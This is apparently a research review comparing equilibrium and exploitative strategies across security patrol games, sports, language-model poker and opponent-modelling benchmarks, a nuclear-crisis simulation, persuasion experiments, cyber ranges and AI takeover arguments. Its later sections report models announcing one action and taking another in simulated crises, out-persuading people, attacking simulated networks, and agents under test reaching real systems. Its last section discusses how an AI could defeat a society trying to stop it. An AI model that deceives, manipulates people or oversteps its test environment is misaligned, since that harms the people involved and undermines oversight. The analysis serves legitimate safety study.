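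Defenders have some control over the rules. They can change procedures, agree on new penalties or hold back an option that nobody has seen them use. Each of these can make an attacker's practice out of date, but the defenders' own staff will also have less practice with the new arrangement. An attacker who suspects such changes can probe for them before committing herself, but she risks showing the defenders a move they hadn't thought of.

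## Has either approach worked against people outside games?

The best field evidence comes from security patrols and professional sport. In nearly all of the security work, the defender computes the strategy and human attackers respond to it, so it is only indirect evidence about AI attackers. It still shows how well strategies calculated from a simplified model work against real people, and how much predicting their behavior helps.

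### Committing to a random schedule

Airport police can't watch every terminal at once, and someone planning an attack can study their patrols first. Researchers model this as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day, and then attacks one target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the usual solution as the random schedule that gives the defender the best expected result if the attacker responds optimally.

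Suppose a single guard protects two gates, with these payoffs:

| | Attacker, gate unguarded | Attacker, gate guarded | Defender, gate unguarded | Defender, gate guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | +3 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Gate B | +1 | −1 | −5 | +1 |

If the defender guards A with probability x, the attacker averages 3 − 4x by attacking A and 2x − 1 by attacking B, which are equal when x is 2/3. If he guards A very slightly less often than that, her best choice is A, and he averages 3x − 2, or about 0, when she attacks it. If she attacks B instead, she loses almost nothing, but he averages −3.

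Because this game isn't zero-sum, a choice that is slightly worse for the attacker can be much worse for the defender. The Stackelberg schedule therefore depends on a prediction that she will choose perfectly. The maximin schedule, the one with the best worst case, needs no prediction. The defender guards gate A a third of the time, which gives him −1 whichever gate she attacks.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* also says the model may not fit every case, since some attackers may not have seen the schedule. In the example, guarding A two-thirds of the time is still the defender's equilibrium strategy if the attacker can't observe it. But she then attacks B a third of the time, and the defender's average payoff falls from 0 to −1. He does better when she can observe the schedule, because it steers her towards A, the gate he minds losing less.

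### Airports, ports and parks

In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise its road checkpoints and dog patrols. Its developers say in *AI for Social Impact* (2020) that, as far as they know, it was the first use of game theory for day-to-day security decisions. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists several successors, including IRIS, which has scheduled US air marshals since 2009, and PROTECT, which schedules Coast Guard patrols. The Coast Guard started using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011 and in New York in early 2012, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

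ARMOR and IRIS assumed that attackers are perfectly rational. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) describes this assumption as unrealistic. PROTECT and PAWS instead allow for attackers who make mistakes. PAWS plans patrols against poachers, and rangers tested it in a Ugandan national park in 2014.

These agencies kept using the programs, but that is weak evidence that the programs stopped attacks. The airport police found significantly more firearms and drugs after they adopted ARMOR, and used it for another ten years. Seizures could have risen because patrols improved, police searched more or smuggling increased, and they don't measure prevented attacks. Attacks on airports are also very rare. If patrols had no effect and an airport were attacked once every 50 years on average, it would still have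 about an 82% chance of going ten years without an attack.

*A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* reports that the Coast Guard called PROTECT's deployment in Boston a success, but deterred attacks are hard to count. Fare evasion is easier to study because it happens every day. *Human-Agent Decision-making* describes field evaluation as a major open challenge until its authors ran a large trial on the Los Angeles Metro, using a program called TRUSTS. The main evidence for detailed comparisons between scheduling methods, though, comes from experiments in which people play the attacker for money.

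### Allowing for imperfect attackers

Quantal response is a model of someone who usually picks good options but sometimes makes mistakes, especially cheap ones. It predicts that she attacks target t with probability

q(t) = exp(λU(t)) / Σ exp(λU(s)),

where U(t) is her average payoff from attacking t, and the sum runs over all targets s. If λ is 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she gets closer to always making the best response. The defender then picks the schedule with the highest average payoff against these probabilities. This is exploitative play with a generic opponent model.

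Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that limits the damage from an attacker's mistakes without predicting which ones she will make. It assumes that she will probably make her best response. If she deviates, the defender's extra loss can be at most β times her own loss from deviating. With β at 0, MATCH gives the same worst-case guarantee as the maximin schedule, and with a very large β it gives the Stackelberg schedule.

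The methods give the following schedules for the two gates. The last column shows the defender's average against an attacker who follows quantal response with λ = 0.75, the value Pita and colleagues used.

| Schedule | Chance of guarding A | Defender's average if she attacks A | If she attacks B | Against quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg (perfect attacker) | 67% | 0 | −3 | −1.50 |
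| MATCH, with β = 1 | 47% | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.95 |
| Quantal response | 43% | −0.7 | −1.6 | −0.93 |
| Maximin | 33% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The defender loses a lot here by assuming a perfect attacker when the attacker is only fairly good. The quantal-response schedule does best against the attacker it predicts, but it beats MATCH only very slightly, even though its prediction is exactly right.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response in a game modelled on Los Angeles airport, with eight gates and three guards. They recruited 363 people online, who played 8,823 games. Before choosing a gate, players saw the payoffs for each one and the probability that it would be guarded. Across 100 newly generated sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and quantal response in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52.

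Players' choices differed significantly from what quantal response predicted in 83 of the 100 cases. Pita and colleagues then took 15 cases that MATCH had won and estimated a separate λ for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value learned in one setting could be badly wrong in another. With the new values, MATCH still won 8 of the 15 cases and quantal response won none. The choice of cases favoured MATCH, but the new predictions also did not fit players' choices in any of the 15.

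### A better model of the attacker

A year later, a group that included two of the same researchers got the opposite result by changing the model. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that people don't work out average payoffs at all. Their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), keeps the formula above but replaces U(t) with a simple score:

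score = w₁ × (chance of a guard) + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

SUQR adds the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, each with its own weight, as someone might when comparing gates at a glance. The correct calculation would multiply each payoff by its probability. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people who played ten games each, and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 respectively. A ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of meeting a guard therefore deterred players as much as losing about 2.7 points of reward, and no reward was above 10. In a test on 100 other sets of payoffs, SUQR's predictions fitted the players' choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

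The new experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. Nguyen and colleagues used 22 sets of payoffs, chosen so that the methods would produce clearly different schedules. The table counts the sets in which one method did significantly better:

| Attackers and setting | SUQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online players, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online players, 8 gates, MATCH improved with SUQR | 5 | 14 | 3 |
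| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online players, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online players, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The second row suggests that most of SUQR's advantage came from the better model, which MATCH could also use. The version of MATCH in that row measured the attacker's mistakes by her SUQR score, and Nguyen and colleagues also used SUQR to choose β. Combining prediction with a limit on losses did almost as well as relying on prediction alone, much as restricted responses did in poker.

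The experts were 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They played somewhat closer to the best response than the online players did, and the SUQR schedule had a smaller advantage against them, but it beat a schedule designed for a perfect attacker in all 22 cases, 19 of them significantly. Nguyen and colleagues had no earlier data on the experts, so they based the weights entirely on online players. A rough model of people in general was therefore useful against skilled attackers whose play had not been used to build it, as Leela's was in chess. Both Nguyen's and Pita's groups gave the defender the attacker's exact payoffs, which a defender may not have outside the laboratory.

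### Poachers who adapt

A poacher who catches an animal in one part of a park may well return there, while one caught by rangers may try somewhere else. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) tested the models against attackers who learn in this way. Online players played poachers placing a snare in a park divided into 25 squares, nine of which had rangers. A map showed the animals and the chance of a ranger in each square. Everyone played five rounds over about two weeks, and after each round the defender fitted the model to their choices and published a new schedule. Each model was tested on a new group, and on average about 38 people per group finished all five rounds.

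The defender had no data at first, so he began with the maximin schedule. In the second round, every existing model did significantly worse than keeping that schedule. In one version of the park, a modified SUQR averaged −5.26 for the defender, compared with −0.18 for maximin. In another, SUQR needed all five rounds to make up its early losses. The model originally behind PAWS did worst throughout, and a defender who followed it would have done better with maximin, which makes no predictions.

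Part of the problem was that the models ignored whether each attack had succeeded. On average, 75% of players who succeeded chose a similar target in the next round, compared with only 52% of those who failed. Kar and colleagues measured similarity by the number of animals, the distance, the penalty and the chance of a ranger, so a similar target could be in a different part of the park.

The models also had little data on schedules that players hadn't faced, because players' responses to one map didn't show how they would respond to a very different one, however many people played. Programs that model poker players have the same difficulty when their only data comes from ordinary games. Five rounds are also far too few for the regret guarantees that protect a defender over a long series of attacks.

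Standard SUQR also failed when Kar and colleagues fitted it to the first round. The weight on guards came out positive, as if poachers preferred guarded squares. They proved that the best schedule against such attackers has no randomness, so some squares would never be guarded. People were actually avoiding heavily guarded squares but paying too little attention to low and moderate risks, and a straight-line weight couldn't represent both. The SUQR version in the comparison used a curved weight to fix this.

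The new model, SHARP, also uses this curve. It treats targets as more attractive after successful attacks on similar ones and less attractive after failures. The adjustment is small when the defender has seen little. It gets a quarter of its full weight after the first round, then a third, a half and finally all of it. SHARP did better than every other model in every round after the first. In the version of the park where SUQR averaged −5.26 in the second round, SHARP averaged −0.10, slightly better than maximin. Without the gradual increase in weight, SHARP did worse, though still better than SUQR.

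Kar and colleagues designed SHARP partly from behaviour in this same game, which may have helped it, although they tested it on new players. They later reported good results against wildlife-security experts at a national park in Indonesia, but the experts were playing the role of poachers in an experiment, so the results don't show how many real animals the schedules would save. In a real park, the defender might have to wait months for each round of data, and a population of rare animals might not survive the early mistakes.

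### Serves and penalty kicks

Athletes also need to be unpredictable, and they get far more practice than airport police. At equilibrium, a tennis player wins the same share of points whether he serves left or right. If one side did better, he would gain by using it more, until the receiver adjusted.

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, tested whether top professionals won equally often when serving left and right, as they should in equilibrium. They used ten long matches and treated each server on each side of the court as a separate contest, which gave them 40 tests. Only one showed a significant difference, and chance alone should produce about two. In that one, from the 1995 US Open, Pete Sampras won 61% of points against Andre Agassi when he served left and 85% when he served right.

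But with around 40 serves in each direction, such a test will usually miss a difference of less than 20 percentage points. Gauriot, Page and Wooders later examined half a million serves. The win rates of the best men still fitted the theory closely, but those of lower-ranked players fitted it less well. Players also changed direction too often to be choosing at random, as Walker and Wooders had already found. *Nash at Wimbledon*, the working-paper version of the larger study, reports this for both men and women. A receiver who noticed the habit could lean towards the side the last serve didn't go to.

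Even the best servers look more predictable on important points. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) studied ten leading servers from 2010 to 2015. It counted serves at the receiver's body as a third option and separated out points that could decide a game. Analysed this way, win rates differed between directions, and players used their best serves more often under pressure. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, for example, John McEnroe served to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time from one side of the court, but only 20% of the time when he was a point from losing the game. By the end of the tie-break, Borg was moving towards his backhand before McEnroe had served.

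This may be sound play. If receivers get better at returning a serve the more they see it, a player has good reason to save his best one for the most important points. Walker and Wooders analysed each serve as a separate game, but in this case a serve also affects later points, so equal win rates on every point are no longer the right test.

Football penalties resemble serves, and researchers who studied them also mostly found what equilibrium predicts. In 2003, Palacios-Huerta couldn't reject the hypothesis that a kicker's options succeed equally often. But another study covered only 459 kicks by more than 100 players, or fewer than five each on average, which is far too few to tell whether any one kicker has a weakness.

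### Too many fastballs

Baseball and American football provide enough data to detect small mistakes. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, analysed more than three million major-league pitches and 125,000 professional football plays. They scored each pitch that ended a batter's turn by OPS, a standard batting measure where higher is better for the batter. Fastballs averaged 0.753 and other pitches 0.620, which suggests pitchers throw too many fastballs.

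That comparison makes fastballs look worse than they are, because pitchers tend to throw them when the batter already has the advantage. When Kovash and Levitt allowed for the count of balls and strikes, the gap between fastballs and changeups, a slower pitch, fell from 0.094 to 0.041. But a gap remained when they compared only pitches by the same pitcher to the same batter at the same count. In football, teams did better on average by passing than by running, yet they ran too often. They also tended to switch between the two, especially after a play failed.

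Kovash and Levitt roughly estimate that correcting these mistakes would gain a football team about one point a game and save a baseball team about 20 runs a season. The baseball figure is only 1.3% of the runs a team gives up. Professionals were therefore close to equilibrium in the sense that even a perfect correction would change few results. A baseball team could still win up to two more games a season, but the gain might be smaller because opponents would adjust as pitchers changed their behavior.

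### Whether the skill carries over

Professionals might have learned to be unpredictable in general, or only in their own sport. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, had professionals play a simple laboratory game with the same structure as a situation they face on the field. The players came very close to equilibrium, and their choices showed no pattern from one round to the next. That would be good evidence for a general skill, but Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, couldn't reproduce the result with professional footballers or world-class poker players.

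The failed replication fits the rest of the laboratory evidence better. Ordinary participants rarely mix their choices in the right proportions, and Gauriot and colleagues suggest that learning to play these games well is much harder than understanding their rules. A tennis professional has spent years learning what happens when opponents can guess his serve. But he may never have calculated a probability, so he would have nothing to apply when the same problem appears as numbers on a screen.

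The security programs calculate explicitly, which makes them easier to move to a new airport or park, but somebody still has to supply the targets and payoffs. Equilibrium play and prediction both worked best in narrow contests with the same few choices, many repetitions and a clear score after each one. Where there was no clear score, as with terrorism at airports, nobody could tell which kind of schedule protected people better. Where attackers had seen only one schedule, predictions did more harm than good until the defender learned to distrust them.

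## How well do present AI systems do either?

Programs built for a single game can already play close to equilibrium or exploit weak opponents, and a few do both. Most systems that companies now sell as general agents are large language models, which learn first from huge amounts of text and then from instructions and problems. They know a lot about game theory and people, but nobody designed them for a particular contest. In tests from 2026, leading models lost steadily to a near-equilibrium poker program. One of them made good use of a description of its opponent but struggled to infer one from the opponent's moves. Language models were also more persuasive than human experts, apparently because they made many more arguments.

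### Poker against a near-equilibrium program

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested 14 versions of language models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponents. The models had no calculators or other tools, and every hand started afresh with the same number of chips. The table gives some of the results after a correction for luck, with standard deviations:

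| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.0 ± 15.1 |
| A player who always folds | 64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4, from 2023 | 136.2 ± 25.6 |

Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, so losing 16 is a heavy defeat. But the models have improved quickly. Slumbot, the specialised program that won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018, lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI in 2022. GPT-5.3 lost at about the same rate. Newer models have come out since the test in March 2026 and may do better.

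These results also give a minimum for exploitability. The value of the game is zero when players take turns in each seat, so a perfect counter-strategy would win at least as much from GPT-5.3 as GTO Wizard AI did, about 0.16 big blinds a hand, allowing for sampling error. Cepheus's exploitability is less than a hundredth of that, though it plays the limit game, where bets are smaller.

GPT-5.3 could be much more exploitable than this test shows, because some bad habits, such as never bluffing in Kuhn poker, lose nothing against equilibrium play. Provost and colleagues found signs that the models have many bad habits. After an opening raise, for example, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. It also misread about 2% of its hands, confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. The researchers work for the company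 that sells GTO Wizard AI, which has an interest in the gap looking large, but they let others test against the program.

General-purpose models are an expensive way to play poker. Playing 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915, about 38 cents each, and took nearly eight minutes a hand. Computing the whole basic strategy for the specialized poker program Pluribus would have cost less than a tenth of that total.

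Older models could sometimes beat weaker programs. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, play 100 games against each of several poker programs. In Leduc hold'em, all eight lost to CFR+, but GPT-4.1-mini finished 60.5 chips ahead of a learning program that doesn't aim for equilibrium. Dai and colleagues conclude that large enough models can exploit such opponents.

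That conclusion goes further than the results support, because a player can profit from an opponent's mistakes without noticing them. A hundred games is also a small sample. If a typical game swings by four chips, luck alone moves the total by about 40 chips. Dai and colleagues replayed each set of deals with the seats reversed, which reduces the luck but doesn't remove it.

They also found that the models' reasoning didn't always match their play. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, concluded that it should fold a weak hand, then raised with it. Larger models were more consistent but still made factual errors. GPT-4o judged a king and a ten weak, though the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.

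Training a model on expert explanations made its reasoning sound more professional without making its play accurate enough. Giving it a solver worked much better. Dai and colleagues report state-of-the-art play from ToolPoker, a language model trained to get its moves from an external poker solver. An AI agent could do the same in any contest that has a solver, so the models' weakness at poker matters less than it seems to. But building a solver requires knowing the contest's rules.

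Specialised programs can also combine the two approaches. Like StratFormer, *AlphaExploitem* (2026) learned to exploit weak opponents in small poker games, and in Leduc hold'em it nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy. When Google launched Game Arena, a site where language models compete at games, it said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialised chess engines would certainly beat every leading language model.

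Tournaments between language models can't show how far the models are from equilibrium play. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a two-player hold'em tournament for the top models, and *Poker Arena* tested seven of them over 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. The results rank the models against one another, but all of them could share the same weakness. *PokerSkill* (2026) claims that language models can play at expert level without training or solvers. The best test of that claim would be a match against an opponent trained to find weaknesses, like the one that beat KataGo.

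### Working out what the opponent will do

An exploitative player must model its opponent and then respond to that model. *SAGE* (2026), which adds equilibrium guidance and opponent tracking to a language model, notes that methods for exploiting opponents commonly depend on inferring a reliable model of the opponent from past play.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested the two steps separately with a hide-and-seek game. Two players choose between two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if they choose the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. A player who tosses a coin averages 0 against anyone. The opponents were programs with known rules, so the researchers could calculate each one's exact beliefs and the probability of each move. The most sophisticated of the main opponents, ToM2, treats the player as a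 learner who may be modelling it.

Some language models did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Over 20 matches of 50 rounds against ToM2, the open model Qwen2.5-72B lost by an average of 13.0 points as seeker and 16.1 as hider. It won only about 18 rounds in 50 because ToM2 could predict its choices. The 3-billion-parameter version of the same model lost by less. Equilibrium play in this game takes almost no calculation, but the player must be able to choose at random.

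Using recorded matches, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 could respond well to a good opponent model but couldn't reliably build one. When told what the opponent believed about the player's next move, it chose the best action in 96% of decisions, compared with 67% without that information. Each condition had only 54 decisions, but the difference is large. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's beliefs from past moves. Its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, which is worse than the error of about 11 points it would have had by always answering 50%.

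Asking models for explicit predictions didn't always help. GPT-5.4 gained about 9 points a match as hider against ToM2 when it had to write down a forecast and a best response before choosing. As seeker it gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. Qwen2.5-32B did far worse with a similar format against an opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one. Some of these comparisons used different prompts and software, so the format may not be the only cause.

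Winning also doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent. Xie and colleagues trained one model by rewarding successful play. Against the opponent that repeats winning moves, it averaged 38 out of a possible 50 points as seeker. It had learned to exploit this simple habit very well, but the skill didn't carry over to other opponents. It roughly broke even against ToM2 and lost to GPT-5.4 by 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider.

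Language models also differ in how readily they adjust to an opponent over repeated interactions. In 2025, Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments covering nearly 32,000 decisions by language models. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and did badly as a result.

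The games Werewolf and Mafia test both prediction and deception. A few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them through discussion. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that ratings from one test, Werewolf Arena, only compare language models with each other, so they don't show how well the models would deceive people. An earlier study put people and language models in the same games, but everyone had to speak in turn, which may have favoured the models. *Hidden in Plain Text* instead compares how accurately a language model can identify the secret players from transcripts of games played by people and games played by models. This allows a direct comparison of people and models, but only of how well they hide from a language model.

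### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne's 2026 study used a much richer setting, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of nuclear-armed states, two to a game. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models received only descriptions of them.

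| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points | Actions within 50 points of announcement | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself.

Payne describes the models as generally accurate forecasters, but the scale makes this hard to judge. Every option from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war lies between 3 and 100, while neighbouring nuclear options are often more than 100 points apart. A forecaster who assumed the other side would repeat its last move might also have scored well in the steadier games.

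The evidence on whether the models adjusted to each other is better, and much of it suggests they did so poorly. When the action was mild, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in the middle of the scale it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its announcements and actions from the last five turns and got reminders of major deceptions for longer, but Payne reports that they still failed to adapt to the pattern.

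Deadlines caused the most damaging errors. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models. In games with a fixed end, it often escalated sharply as time ran out, and it won six out of eight. Claude and Gemini had relied on its earlier restraint to predict its moves. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

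To the loser, this looks like a feigned habit in poker. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built up the reputation on purpose. A simpler explanation is that it chose restraint until restraint meant certain defeat. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, several of which described threats to the state's survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The models sometimes recognised a danger without acting on it. GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was likely to read restraint as weakness, but kept showing it. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated dramatically on the same turn. An outsider who read their reasoning could still have been wrong about what they would do.

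Claude won every game without a deadline, but it may not have won by understanding its opponents. In the simulation, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A player could therefore do well with very little prediction if it kept escalating further than the other side. A better test would compare two models that differed only in whether they could see the opponent's history. All the opponents were also language models, so the results are little evidence of how well these systems would predict a human government.

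### Predicting and steering people

Researchers were training programs to steer human choices before the current language models existed. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to imitate how people learn from rewards. They then trained an adversary against that network and tested the adversary on new people. In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided when each would give a reward. It had to assign both options the same number of rewards, but it got people to choose its target about 70% of the time, partly by using up the other option's rewards when they were unlikely to choose it.

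The adversary started with a general model of human learning and updated it with each person's choices during the experiment. This is fairly pure exploitative play. It worked in a task with two options, immediate feedback and an adversary that controlled every payoff, and participants had no reason to think anyone was steering them.

Centaur, a language model, covers far more kinds of choice. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

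For each prediction, though, Centaur could see what the person had done so far. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it generate behaviour itself and found systematic differences from human data. An attacker planning several moves ahead would need a model that can generate behaviour accurately, because she has to predict how people would respond to events that haven't happened yet. Participants in psychology experiments also aren't usually trying to outwit the program predicting them.

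The strongest evidence that language models can influence people comes from persuasion experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for cash prizes.

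The advantage seems to have come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and people were poor at telling which claims were false.

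The AI did better on all ten topics and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, while keeping the same basic strategy of providing information. This suggests generally effective behaviour much more than insight into individuals. Earlier studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to a person adds much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that one from 2024 found a significant benefit from matching messages to psychological profiles, while a larger one from 2025 found only small effects.

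Making many arguments may even replace predicting which ones will work. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that someone who hears more arguments is more likely to hear one that appeals to them. A persuader who can make 37 claims therefore has less need to guess which will work on a particular listener than one who can make only ten. The study can't separate this from other explanations, such as people treating a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The AI could also respond to what each person wrote, so it probably still adjusted to individuals somewhat.

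The results extend to behaviour, at least for small stakes. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

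These conversations had no defender. Participants were paid volunteers, nobody warned them during the conversation, and no rival argued the other side. An organisation that noticed a persuasion campaign could limit access to its staff, require a second opinion or run its own AI system to answer the claims. The conversations did not test how well the persuader would do against those responses, where the ability to predict people might matter more.

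### Computer networks without defenders

A network with people guarding it would test whether an AI system can handle defenders who respond. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built by experts. One range, The Last Ones, represents a 32-step attack on a corporate network and takes people around 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 steps per attempt. In results from May 2026, one model completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

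None of these results involved active defenders. AISI said in April and again in July that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. A model on such a range can try one approach after another without anyone changing the network in response. The problem may be very hard, but strategically it resembles rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always shows rock, because the weakness the model has to find stays in place. Since alerts carry no penalty, the model also has no reason to predict what a defender would notice.

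AISI itself also says the results show that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but not how models would perform against defended business systems. Its researchers also spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, which AISI calls a defended cloud environment. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But looking for mistakes in a copy doesn't test how models perform against staff who respond to an intrusion.

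A better experiment would run the same model against a defender with a fixed routine, a defender who adapts, and no defender. If the model did almost as well in all three, its methods would not depend much on predicting people. If it did well against the fixed routine and badly against the adaptive defender, adapting would be a real protection.

In several incidents during 2026, AI agents under test reached or tried to reach real computer systems. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* (2026) reports that AISI discovered one case after its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. This is evidence that the defenders were watching, but it doesn't show that the agents anticipated the defenders' actions.

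## Which approach would an AI takeover require?

Nobody has tested an AI system against a society that was trying to stop it, so people who argue about takeover rely on analogies with chess, weather forecasting and conquest. They mostly ask whether the system would win, and seldom directly address whether it would have to predict its opponents, though their arguments often depend on whether it would.

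### The Stockfish analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, an AI system that thinks and plans far better than any person. A page of the book's online supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, compares such a system to the chess engine Stockfish. A person can't predict Stockfish's moves unless she is about as good at chess as Stockfish, but she can easily predict that it will beat her. Similarly, a smarter AI system's individual moves would be harder to predict, but people could be more confident that it would achieve its goals.

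This argument is about how well people can forecast the AI system, not whether the system has to forecast people. Stockfish doesn't have to, since it looks for moves that hold up against the strongest replies it can find. But Stockfish can list every legal move and normally starts with as many pieces as its opponent. By the rating formula, titotal had about one chance in 1.3 million of beating it from the normal starting position, but won nine games in ten with an extra queen. Someone who knew only which player was stronger would have picked the wrong winner in almost all of those games.

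Forecasts about Stockfish also rest on a long record. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online AI alignment reference, explains that if an agent's past actions have kept producing the same result, observers can guess that this result is its goal and expect it again. No AI system has a record of takeovers on which to base such a forecast. In a simple enough contest, greater intelligence stops helping. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, in which even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy.

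A system could also win without understanding everything about the contest. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. A human can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search reaches the end of the game under the fifty-move rule. A reader explains that the developers accept only changes that pass self-play tests, and that recognising these "fortresses" hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. Stockfish is still more than 800 rating points above the human record, and the essay concludes that an AI system with similar gaps could still win a fight for control of the future. That is plausible, but defenders who knew about a gap could steer the contest towards it, much as Restrepo did when he blocked the position to draw against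 Leela.

### Moves nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people don't know all the possible moves. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, they expect a superintelligence to find strategies that no human can currently anticipate, using science that people don't yet understand. They compare the conflict to one between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army.

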